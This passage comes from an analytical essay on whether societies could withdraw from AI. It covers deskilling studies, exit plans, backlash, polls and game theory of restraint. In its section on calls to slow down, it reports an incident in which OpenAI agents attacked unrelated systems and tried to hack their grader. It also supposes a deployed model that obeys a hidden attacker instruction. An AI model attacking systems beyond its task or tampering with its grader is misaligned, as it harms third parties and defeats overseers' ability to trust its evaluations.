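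Recovery was slowest where the AI was most deeply built into other systems, which fits the earlier evidence that reorganising around AI makes it harder to go back. But five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Pentagon's recovery may have been slow because the Pentagon is slow to change most things.

The column on other AI shows that in every row people could turn to a substitute that did much the same job. The Italian ban and the outages came closest to a real withdrawal, because some people briefly had no AI they knew how to use. In both cases output fell noticeably, but nothing collapsed.

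### From a few weeks to a whole economy

Italy's ban came so early that nearly every programmer it affected had learned to work without ChatGPT. A similar ban in 2026 would affect more users, including people who had relied on AI for more than three years and some who had never held a job without it. Suppose 90% of programmers used AI instead of 30%, that all of them lost it, and that each still produced 43.5% less. The average loss would be 39%, compared with the 8.7% that *Beyond Code* measured. These inputs are as speculative as before, but they show why a mild result from 2023 offers little reassurance about a general withdrawal now.

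The loss per person might grow as people get out of practice, or as AI takes on work that is harder to do by hand. But it might shrink over a long withdrawal, because people would reorganise in ways that are not worth the trouble for a month, perhaps by dropping low-value tasks, bringing back older software or hiring. None of the Italian studies could observe such changes, since the ban ended before anyone had much reason to make them.

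Removing AI from a whole economy would also take away the help that people in these cases got from elsewhere. Italian programmers could use code written abroad by people who still had ChatGPT, and the Pentagon could call on OpenAI, Google and xAI. Shortages in one sector would hold up others. An office with enough staff might still be unable to work because its software supplier had too few.

Withdrawing AI from everyone would remove the part of the loss that comes from falling behind rivals who still have it. That would matter most to blockchain traders and others who use AI mainly to compete with one another. It would help hospitals little, because their patients would be just as ill whether or not other hospitals had AI.

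This evidence applies best to limited withdrawals. If a government wanted to remove one company's model, the Pentagon's experience suggests allowing well over half a year for deeply embedded systems, though ordinary office use could end in days, judging by the civilian agencies. Withdrawing all AI from systems like the Pentagon's would probably take at least seven months, because people or older software would have to replace it instead of another model.

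Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and needed several. Having several suppliers is a sensible precaution against losing one, but analysts who can always turn to another model get no practice working without AI.

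## Whether people could take the work back

A fallback that depends on people's skills can disappear if experts who hand part of their job to AI lose skills, or if beginners who have always had AI never gain them. Researchers have looked for lost skills mainly among doctors and pilots, and for failures to learn mainly among programmers and students.

### Doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they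 found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, that they found per examination barely changed.

Poland suspended its bowel screening programme at the same time, in January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence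 in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

A further doubt is that doctors also found fewer adenomas with the AI switched on, in 25.3% of examinations compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. They may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents.

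A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when AI is withdrawn. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

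| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after giving it up |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after giving it up |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after giving up AI than before. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment for differences between patients. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning during the trial could have hidden some loss. Two of them also did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

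*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a three-year Japanese study with a similar result. Doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they began using AI, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered one centre, and its team included developers of the AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning and treats the Polish result as an early signal, which seems about right.

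Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. A doctor who expects the AI back tomorrow may look less carefully today than one who knows it has gone for good. This is an encouraging sign that AI could be withdrawn, but these doctors had still steered the camera and examined every patient themselves, while the AI only marked areas on the screen. A clerk whose AI reads the file, makes the decision and writes the letter gets much less practice.

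### What pilots forget

Airlines have had this problem for longer, because autopilots do most of the flying on a modern airliner. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

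Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigational step and noticing that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but the result matters for AI, which mostly takes over mental work. A claims handler who has used AI to weigh the evidence for five years may have trouble deciding a claim without it, even if they still remember how to fill in the form.

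### Beginners who never learn

*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a European position paper, distinguishes "deskilling", or losing a skill, from "never-skilling", which can happen when clinicians rely on AI before they have mastered the basics. An expert who has lost a skill may need only a refresher, but someone who never had it needs full training and a person to teach them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library and randomly chose which could use an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz. According to Anthropic, where the research was done, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI users finished in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The Decoder's *AI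 coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* points out that programmers without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library.

One critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) objects that the trial shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. That is a fair objection to applying the result to experts, but every beginner has to learn something new. A more serious weakness is that the trial covered a single short session, so it cannot show whether the AI users would have caught up over a few months of work.

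Two later studies of other skills point in the same direction, although neither repeats the trial. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles without AI, then a round in which they could ask for AI help, then more puzzles without it. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. People who struggle are also more likely to ask, which may explain some of the difference.

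*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The study suggests that contests that ban AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. Exams without AI could therefore help preserve people's ability to do the work themselves, since they give students a reason to learn it and show employers who has.

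A failure to train beginners takes a long time to show. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers spread evenly over 40-year careers, so that 25 retire each year, and from now on no newcomer learns to work without AI. After ten years 750 people could still do the work unaided, and after 20 years 500 could. Tests of experienced staff would find nothing wrong during those 20 years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data have the same weakness, because they record how people use the skills they already have far better than whether the next generation is developing any. It adds that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

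### A model of sudden skill loss

*The enrichment paradox*, a March 2026 paper by Park, Kim and Han, combines practice, forgetting and delegation in one model. It follows human capability, *H*, which runs from 0 for no skill to 1 for full skill, and delegation, *D*, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The AI's own capability, *K*, stays fixed. Human capability changes at the rate

*α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

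The term before the minus sign represents learning. It contains 1 − *D* because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. They learn faster when they have some skill to build on, and more slowly as they approach mastery. *ε*, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. *α* and *β* set the rates of learning and forgetting, respectively.

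Delegation changes at the rate

*γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*).

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. The parameters *γ* and *δ* set the strength of these two influences. The two equations form a loop, because people who delegate practice less and become less skilled, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads them to delegate more.

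Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90 and at 0.05 when *K* was 0.95. They put the point of steepest decline, *K*\*, at about 0.85, and near it a small improvement in AI causes a large loss of human skill.

This drop appears only in the simulation, where random variation pushes some people into the loop. In the equations alone, people who have full skill and delegate nothing can stay that way as long as *K* is below 1. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is already slightly better than they are. The threshold may partly reflect that starting point, which matters a great deal in this model.

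### Recovery and practice

In the model, people who have lost nearly all of a skill regain it slowly, because they have little to build on. The paper says that going from no skill to half of full skill without AI would take about 2,000 time units, but this conflicts with the recovery time of 78 it gives elsewhere. Solving the equation with the paper's values gives about 92, and more than half of that time is spent reaching the first tenth of full skill. The time units aren't tied to weeks or years, so the paper's warning that a decade of delegation could take centuries to undo has little support even within the model.

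People who regularly work without AI keep more skill and then need less time to recover. The table gives the paper's results for *K* = 0.9. The last column comes from solving the learning equation for a person of average capability, with the paper's value of *α* = 0.05.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Capability kept | Time units to regain half of full skill after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 | 32 |
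| 10% | 0.218 | 25 |
| 20% | 0.305 | 16 |
| 30% | 0.418 | 6 |
| 40% | 0.528 | None |

Doing a fifth of all tasks without AI raises skill from 0.159 with no rule to 0.305, which is the 92% gain mentioned earlier but still less than a third of full skill. The baseline already includes some practice, because the simulated AI fails 5% of the time. An organisation that followed the 20% rule would recover about twice as fast, but it could not carry on as normal on the day it lost its AI.

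These results rest mostly on assumptions. The data concern how fast people forget, and the paper sets each forgetting rate from a single observed decline. Because 38% of pilots failed certain tasks, it assumes that pilots lost 38% of their skill. For doctors, it uses the Polish study and assumes they used AI continuously, although they worked without it in almost half of their examinations. If the doctors lost skill despite doing that much unaided work, a 20% rule might achieve less than the model predicts. If they only became less attentive, the forgetting rate is too high.

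Park, Kim and Han also fitted the learning equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but much else changed in schools over those years, and the exercise does not test whether skill collapses at a particular level of AI capability. They acknowledge this and call *K*\* "a model-derived hypothesis". By their benchmark-based estimate, AI capability reached 0.86 in March 2023 and 0.96 by April 2025. No study has found a general collapse in human skill since then, although the model does not predict how many years a collapse would take.

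The model also treats an expert who has forgotten most of a skill like a beginner at the same skill level, but people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. A separate calculation in the paper accounts for this with a larger *ε*, which cuts the recovery time from 78 units to 28. The paper's most pessimistic results therefore apply better to a workforce that never learned the job than to one that is out of practice.

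### Keeping a fallback on purpose

Skeptics of irreversible dependence can reply that organisations need not lose the ability to work without AI. People already prepare for the loss of technologies they rely on. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then resumed in 2015 because of concern that attackers could disable GPS. When it resumed, it could still find textbooks, sextants and teachers.

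The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. A bank that rents AI to assess loans would normally need such a plan. The bank must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to customers. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. Its contract must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running. The plan must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically.

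This requirement would have made several of the withdrawals in 2026 more orderly, but a bank can comply by planning to move from one AI company to another. The act does not require the bank to keep loan officers who can work without AI. A regulator could close this gap by asking for a second plan that assumes no comparable AI is available.

Researchers and regulators have suggested ways to preserve the skills themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled sessions with the AI off, and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. They do not consider every loss of skill harmful, since a doctor who spends less time searching for polyps may spend more on judging which ones matter. The danger comes when a hospital fails to keep the skills it would need if the AI broke down or gave misleading results. American aviation regulators advised airlines in 2013 and 2017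 to have pilots fly by hand more often.

### Whether anyone tests the plans

Firms seldom publish the results of their exit tests, so the evidence on whether their exit plans would work is indirect. In 2024, European supervisors ran a trial of the registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts. About 1,000 firms took part, and only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, so many of the mistakes were probably minor. But a firm needs an accurate list of its suppliers before it can plan to leave them.

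The same year, the European Central Bank tested 109 banks with a hypothetical cyberattack that ruined the databases of their main systems. It required 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery test. The banks generally had plans, but the central bank found room for improvement. Such an exercise measures how quickly a bank can restore its technology, whereas withdrawing from AI would require staff to work without it.

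Even aviation, which takes drills more seriously than most industries, has had gaps in monitoring manual practice. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the Federal Aviation Administration was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, three years after the agency had first advised them to do so more.

An office manager could run a simple, useful drill by switching off the AI for a day without warning and counting the cases that staff completed correctly. Comparing that total with the normal workload would show how much of it they could handle without AI. The drill would also show which work nobody could do at all.

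### What a fallback costs

Practice costs more as AI becomes more useful. If AI lets a worker do *m* times as much, and the worker spends a share *s* of the time without it, the share of output lost is

*s*(1 − 1/*m*).

Park, Kim and Han assume that productivity falls by about 20% on days without AI, which comes to 4% over a week with one such day. That is a modest loss, but it is based on AI making people only a quarter more productive. In the invented office B, where AI lets 30 workers do the work of 100, one AI-free day a week would reduce output by 14%. The office would need about five more workers to make up for it.

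Drills would keep those 35 people in practice, but without the other 65 workers they could still handle only 350 cases a day by hand. Keeping all 100 workers on the payroll would cancel the savings from AI. It would be cheaper to keep a reserve of former staff, as armed forces do, and pay them to come back for a week's practice each year. For 65 people that would cost 65 weeks' wages a year, little more than one full-time post, plus whatever it took to persuade them to stay available.

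Nobody has tested whether a week a year would be enough, and the reserve would shrink as its members aged unless the office trained new ones. The reserve would also be less reliable if a whole sector stopped using AI at once, since many reservists would already be working for other firms that needed them.

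## Whether governments, firms and the public would choose to withdraw

Reservists and exit plans help only if somebody decides to use them. Forecasts that AI will become too disruptive to withdraw usually assume that nobody will do so in time. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this assumption ignores much of what people do when a technology threatens them.

### Resistance to AI, and resistance to giving it up

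Jedlička's August 2026 paper examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. Both scenarios rely on feedback that only makes the risk worse, such as when one firm adopts AI and its rivals follow to keep up. Jedlička objects that feedback can also slow a process down. Layoffs can lead to strikes, and fear of AI can lead to laws against it.

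Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use it. Jedlička expects more disputes of this kind, because many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals who may organise better than the textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. But the screenwriters won while the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will weaken workers' bargaining power, resistance has to succeed before that happens.

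Jedlička also describes an "AI-loyalist" bloc that could defend AI against those who lost their jobs to it. The bloc could include AI entrepreneurs and the employees of AI companies, their suppliers and the firms that run their infrastructure, since these employees' livelihoods depend on AI continuing to spread. It would have money and political power. Some people might join out of affection, having grown up with AI tutors or companions, while others might come to resent a system that tells them what to do. The bloc would presumably grow as AI spread, so opponents would face a stronger one if they waited. Quebec's asbestos industry, with the support of only two small towns, helped delay a ban for decades.

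The outcome could also differ between countries. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb job losses with less conflict than the United States, and that China's government can control the use of AI and the public debate about it. *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about such differences.

This is a good objection to any forecast in which people lose control of their institutions and hardly protest, but it does not show that the protesters would win. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička describes different courses events could take but does not say which is likely.

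### What the backlash has stopped

Protest has so far done more to stop data centres than to stop people using AI. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. By September 2026, Politics and Rights Review's *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (2026) was describing the protests as a force in national elections.

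A blocked project may move or change. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer then pursued a version outside the city limits that would need much less water. Residents who fight a data centre often worry about water, noise and electricity bills, and they can win without anyone giving up AI. Their victories make computing scarcer and more expensive, which could slow the growth of reliance, but the models keep running elsewhere.

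Some politicians want to go much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, so it might cover existing models as well as future ones. The magazine Reason claimed in a November headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The bill has not become law. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

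### Worried people who keep using AI

American voters are more sympathetic to a slowdown than their government is. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls.

| Poll, 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI | 59% said it was moving too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | What AI companies should do | 12% said stop, 43% slow down |
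| Quinnipiac, September | What companies should do until someone can evaluate their systems' safety | 30% said stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, September | The development of AI | 64% said it was too fast |
| Economist/YouGov, October | The advance of AI | 71% said it was too quick |

Support for stopping depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was two and a half times as high when Quinnipiac proposed a temporary stop, until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, as when CBS offered stopping without a condition. Four polls gave results by party. Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four, but in three of them most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast.

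None of these questions was about whether people would give up AI they already use. People's behavior suggests that many would not. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users of AI also tend to fear it more, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) found that excitement and nervousness are nearly equal across 32 countries, and that the same people often feel both. A worried user may support a law that binds everyone but see no reason to stop alone.

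People outside the West worry much less about AI. GlobeScan polled people in 34 countries in September 2026 for The Economist, which concluded that the Western backlash had hardly spread. *AI: Loved Abroad, Doubted and Resisted at Home* (Parekh, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten people in Nigeria and Vietnam expected AI to improve their lives and benefit humanity. In China, about 85% thought it would benefit humanity. Opinion was more negative than positive in the United States, Canada and France, and only just positive in Britain. The poll was online, so it probably overrepresented people comfortable with technology, especially in poorer countries. But a Gallup survey of 37 countries found much the same pattern, with positive feelings outweighing negative ones in 34 of them.

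The countries that could most easily do without AI tend to be the most enthusiastic about it. In Kenya, only about 9% of working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, but 85% of people surveyed by GlobeScan said it would change their lives for the better. This optimism comes mostly from people who have used AI little, and layoffs could change it. For now, a government that wanted a worldwide withdrawal from AI would struggle to find public support in most of Asia and Africa.

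Even Western opinion is less hostile to AI than the American polls suggest. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a survey of nine countries in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of respondents were neutral about AI's merits or did not know. Dessewffy finds that people want rules for AI rather than bans.

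Jedlička was right to expect opposition and large differences between countries, both of which already exist. But the opposition is strongest against building more AI, and there is little sign of a mass movement to remove AI from offices, schools and hospitals. That could change quickly after a disaster. Jedlička notes that revolutions and other upheavals have often surprised even their participants, so polls taken in a calm year are a poor guide to what voters would demand in a crisis.

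### Two games between rivals

A government that wants to withdraw AI also has to consider what its rivals would do. Suppose two countries each choose between keeping AI and giving it up. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| What the two countries do | AI is useful | AI is useful but endangers its user |
|---|---|---|
| This country alone keeps AI | 4 | 2 |
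| Both withdraw | 3 | 3 |
| Both keep AI | 2 | 1 |
| This country alone withdraws | 0 | 0 |

When AI is merely useful, each country does better by keeping it, whatever the other does. Keeping AI gives a country a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival withdraws, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival doesn't. Both therefore keep AI and get 2, although each would get 3 if both withdrew. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone do not solve it, because each country gains by breaking its promise.

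When AI also endangers the country that uses it, a country that keeps AI while its rival withdraws gets only 2. A country that expects its rival to withdraw now does better by withdrawing too, which gets it 3, so joint withdrawal is stable. Joint use is also stable, because a country that withdraws alone gets 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. If a country thinks its rival will withdraw with probability *p*, its average payoff is 3*p* from withdrawing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from keeping AI. Withdrawing is better when *p* is above one half, so each country must think its rival is more likely than not to withdraw.

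*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the winner might lose control of what it built. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the right-hand column above, but only after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also consider mutual restraint the rational choice for both countries. By contrast, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that prefer joint restraint but will each push ahead if nobody monitors them, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

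Which game countries are in depends on how dangerous AI is and how dangerous their leaders believe it to be, so arithmetic cannot determine it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates how high the risk must be to change the game if each player must either always develop AI safely or always develop it unsafely. With the experiment's payoffs, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk to an unsafe developer is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, either racing or safety can be stable, and above 92% only safety is. Other payoffs would move these thresholds, but leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could still see good reason to race.

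Inspection can help in both games. Suppose inspectors monitoring the chips might catch a country that secretly kept its AI, early enough for its rival to start using AI again. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheating country that was caught would get 2 instead of 4. If the chance of being caught were above one half, cheating would yield less on average than the 3 from keeping the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds that a country will accept verification only if the burden is no greater than its gain from cooperation. With the payoffs in the table, that limit is 1 when AI is merely useful and 2 when it is dangerous, so a shared fear of AI would also make governments more willing to accept intrusive inspections.

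Competing firms face the same problem, but a government can penalise them, whereas no authority can penalise both the United States and China. If one bank gave up AI, it might lose customers to the others. A regulator could solve this by penalising every bank that kept AI. With the payoffs for useful AI, any penalty above 2 would make withdrawal the better choice whatever the other banks did.

The case for a trust dilemma is strongest for very powerful systems that might escape their makers' control, and much weaker for the AI that people use every day. A chatbot that answers a bank's customers poses little danger to the bank, so the bank is in the first game. So is a country deciding whether its factories should keep their scheduling software. The argument gives governments a reason to agree on limits for future systems, but much less reason to remove the AI they already have.

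### Calls to slow down

The leaders of the largest AI companies now say publicly that development is too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons. First, he writes that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. Second, he cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

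Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with governments helping where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI safer.

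Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development would not take AI away from anyone. He writes that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The essay also proposes a law with safety tests, outside evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

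On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

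These proposals are some evidence that firms would accept restraint, but only restraint that does them little harm if their rivals accept it too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A market leader has less to lose from slowing down than a company trying to catch up. No company has offered to withdraw products that its customers rely on.

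President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", treating AI as a prize rather than a danger to the winner. His administration has still set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

China's position is less clear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that this risks provoking China into one. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese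 outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

Such statements are easy to make, and a government can issue warnings while racing ahead. They still matter in a trust dilemma, where each side needs evidence that the other also sees AI as dangerous. But a shared fear may not be enough if an agreement favours one side. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose joint restraint were worth only 1.5 to China, because it would preserve the American lead. China would then do better by going ahead alone, which would be worth 2, even though AI was dangerous. Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States threaten to restrict trade, so that refusing a deal would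 be worse for China. Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping the export controls that hold China back, and those controls could make the deal less attractive to China.

### When halting new models would not be enough

All these proposals deal with future AI. A halt that left existing models running, as Barnett proposes, would badly hurt investors and AI companies but barely affect most users. The polls suggest that many American voters would accept such a halt, but nobody has shown that they would accept losing the AI they already have.

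Barnett's halt depends on existing models being safe enough to leave running. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They could search for forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons, or allow chips to run only approved models. Either approach would have to cover small sites as well as large data centres.

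That point may be close. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous. A month later, Amodei attributed AI's faster progress mainly to its growing role in building its successors. If today's best models can already do much of that work, some of them may meet Barnett's second condition, and a halt on training that still let them do research might not hold for long. Governments could bar them from AI research but let them answer customers and write reports, which would be far less disruptive than switching them off.

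A halt would also be too weak if people found a serious fault in models already in wide use. Suppose investigators learned that the models running a country's payment systems would obey a hidden instruction from an attacker. Stopping the next generation would leave those models running. Banks would have to replace them with older or safer ones, or go back to working without AI. If the banks had kept little ability to do either, a government might hesitate to order the change even if it had no doubt about the fault.

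A halt also would not stop the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since firms could keep replacing people with the models they already had. It might even encourage them to, because some employers now hesitate to rebuild a department around a model that will be out of date in six months. Office B could cut its staff from 100 to 30 during a halt as easily as before one. Governments that wanted to keep the option of withdrawal would have to use the halt to preserve the fallback.
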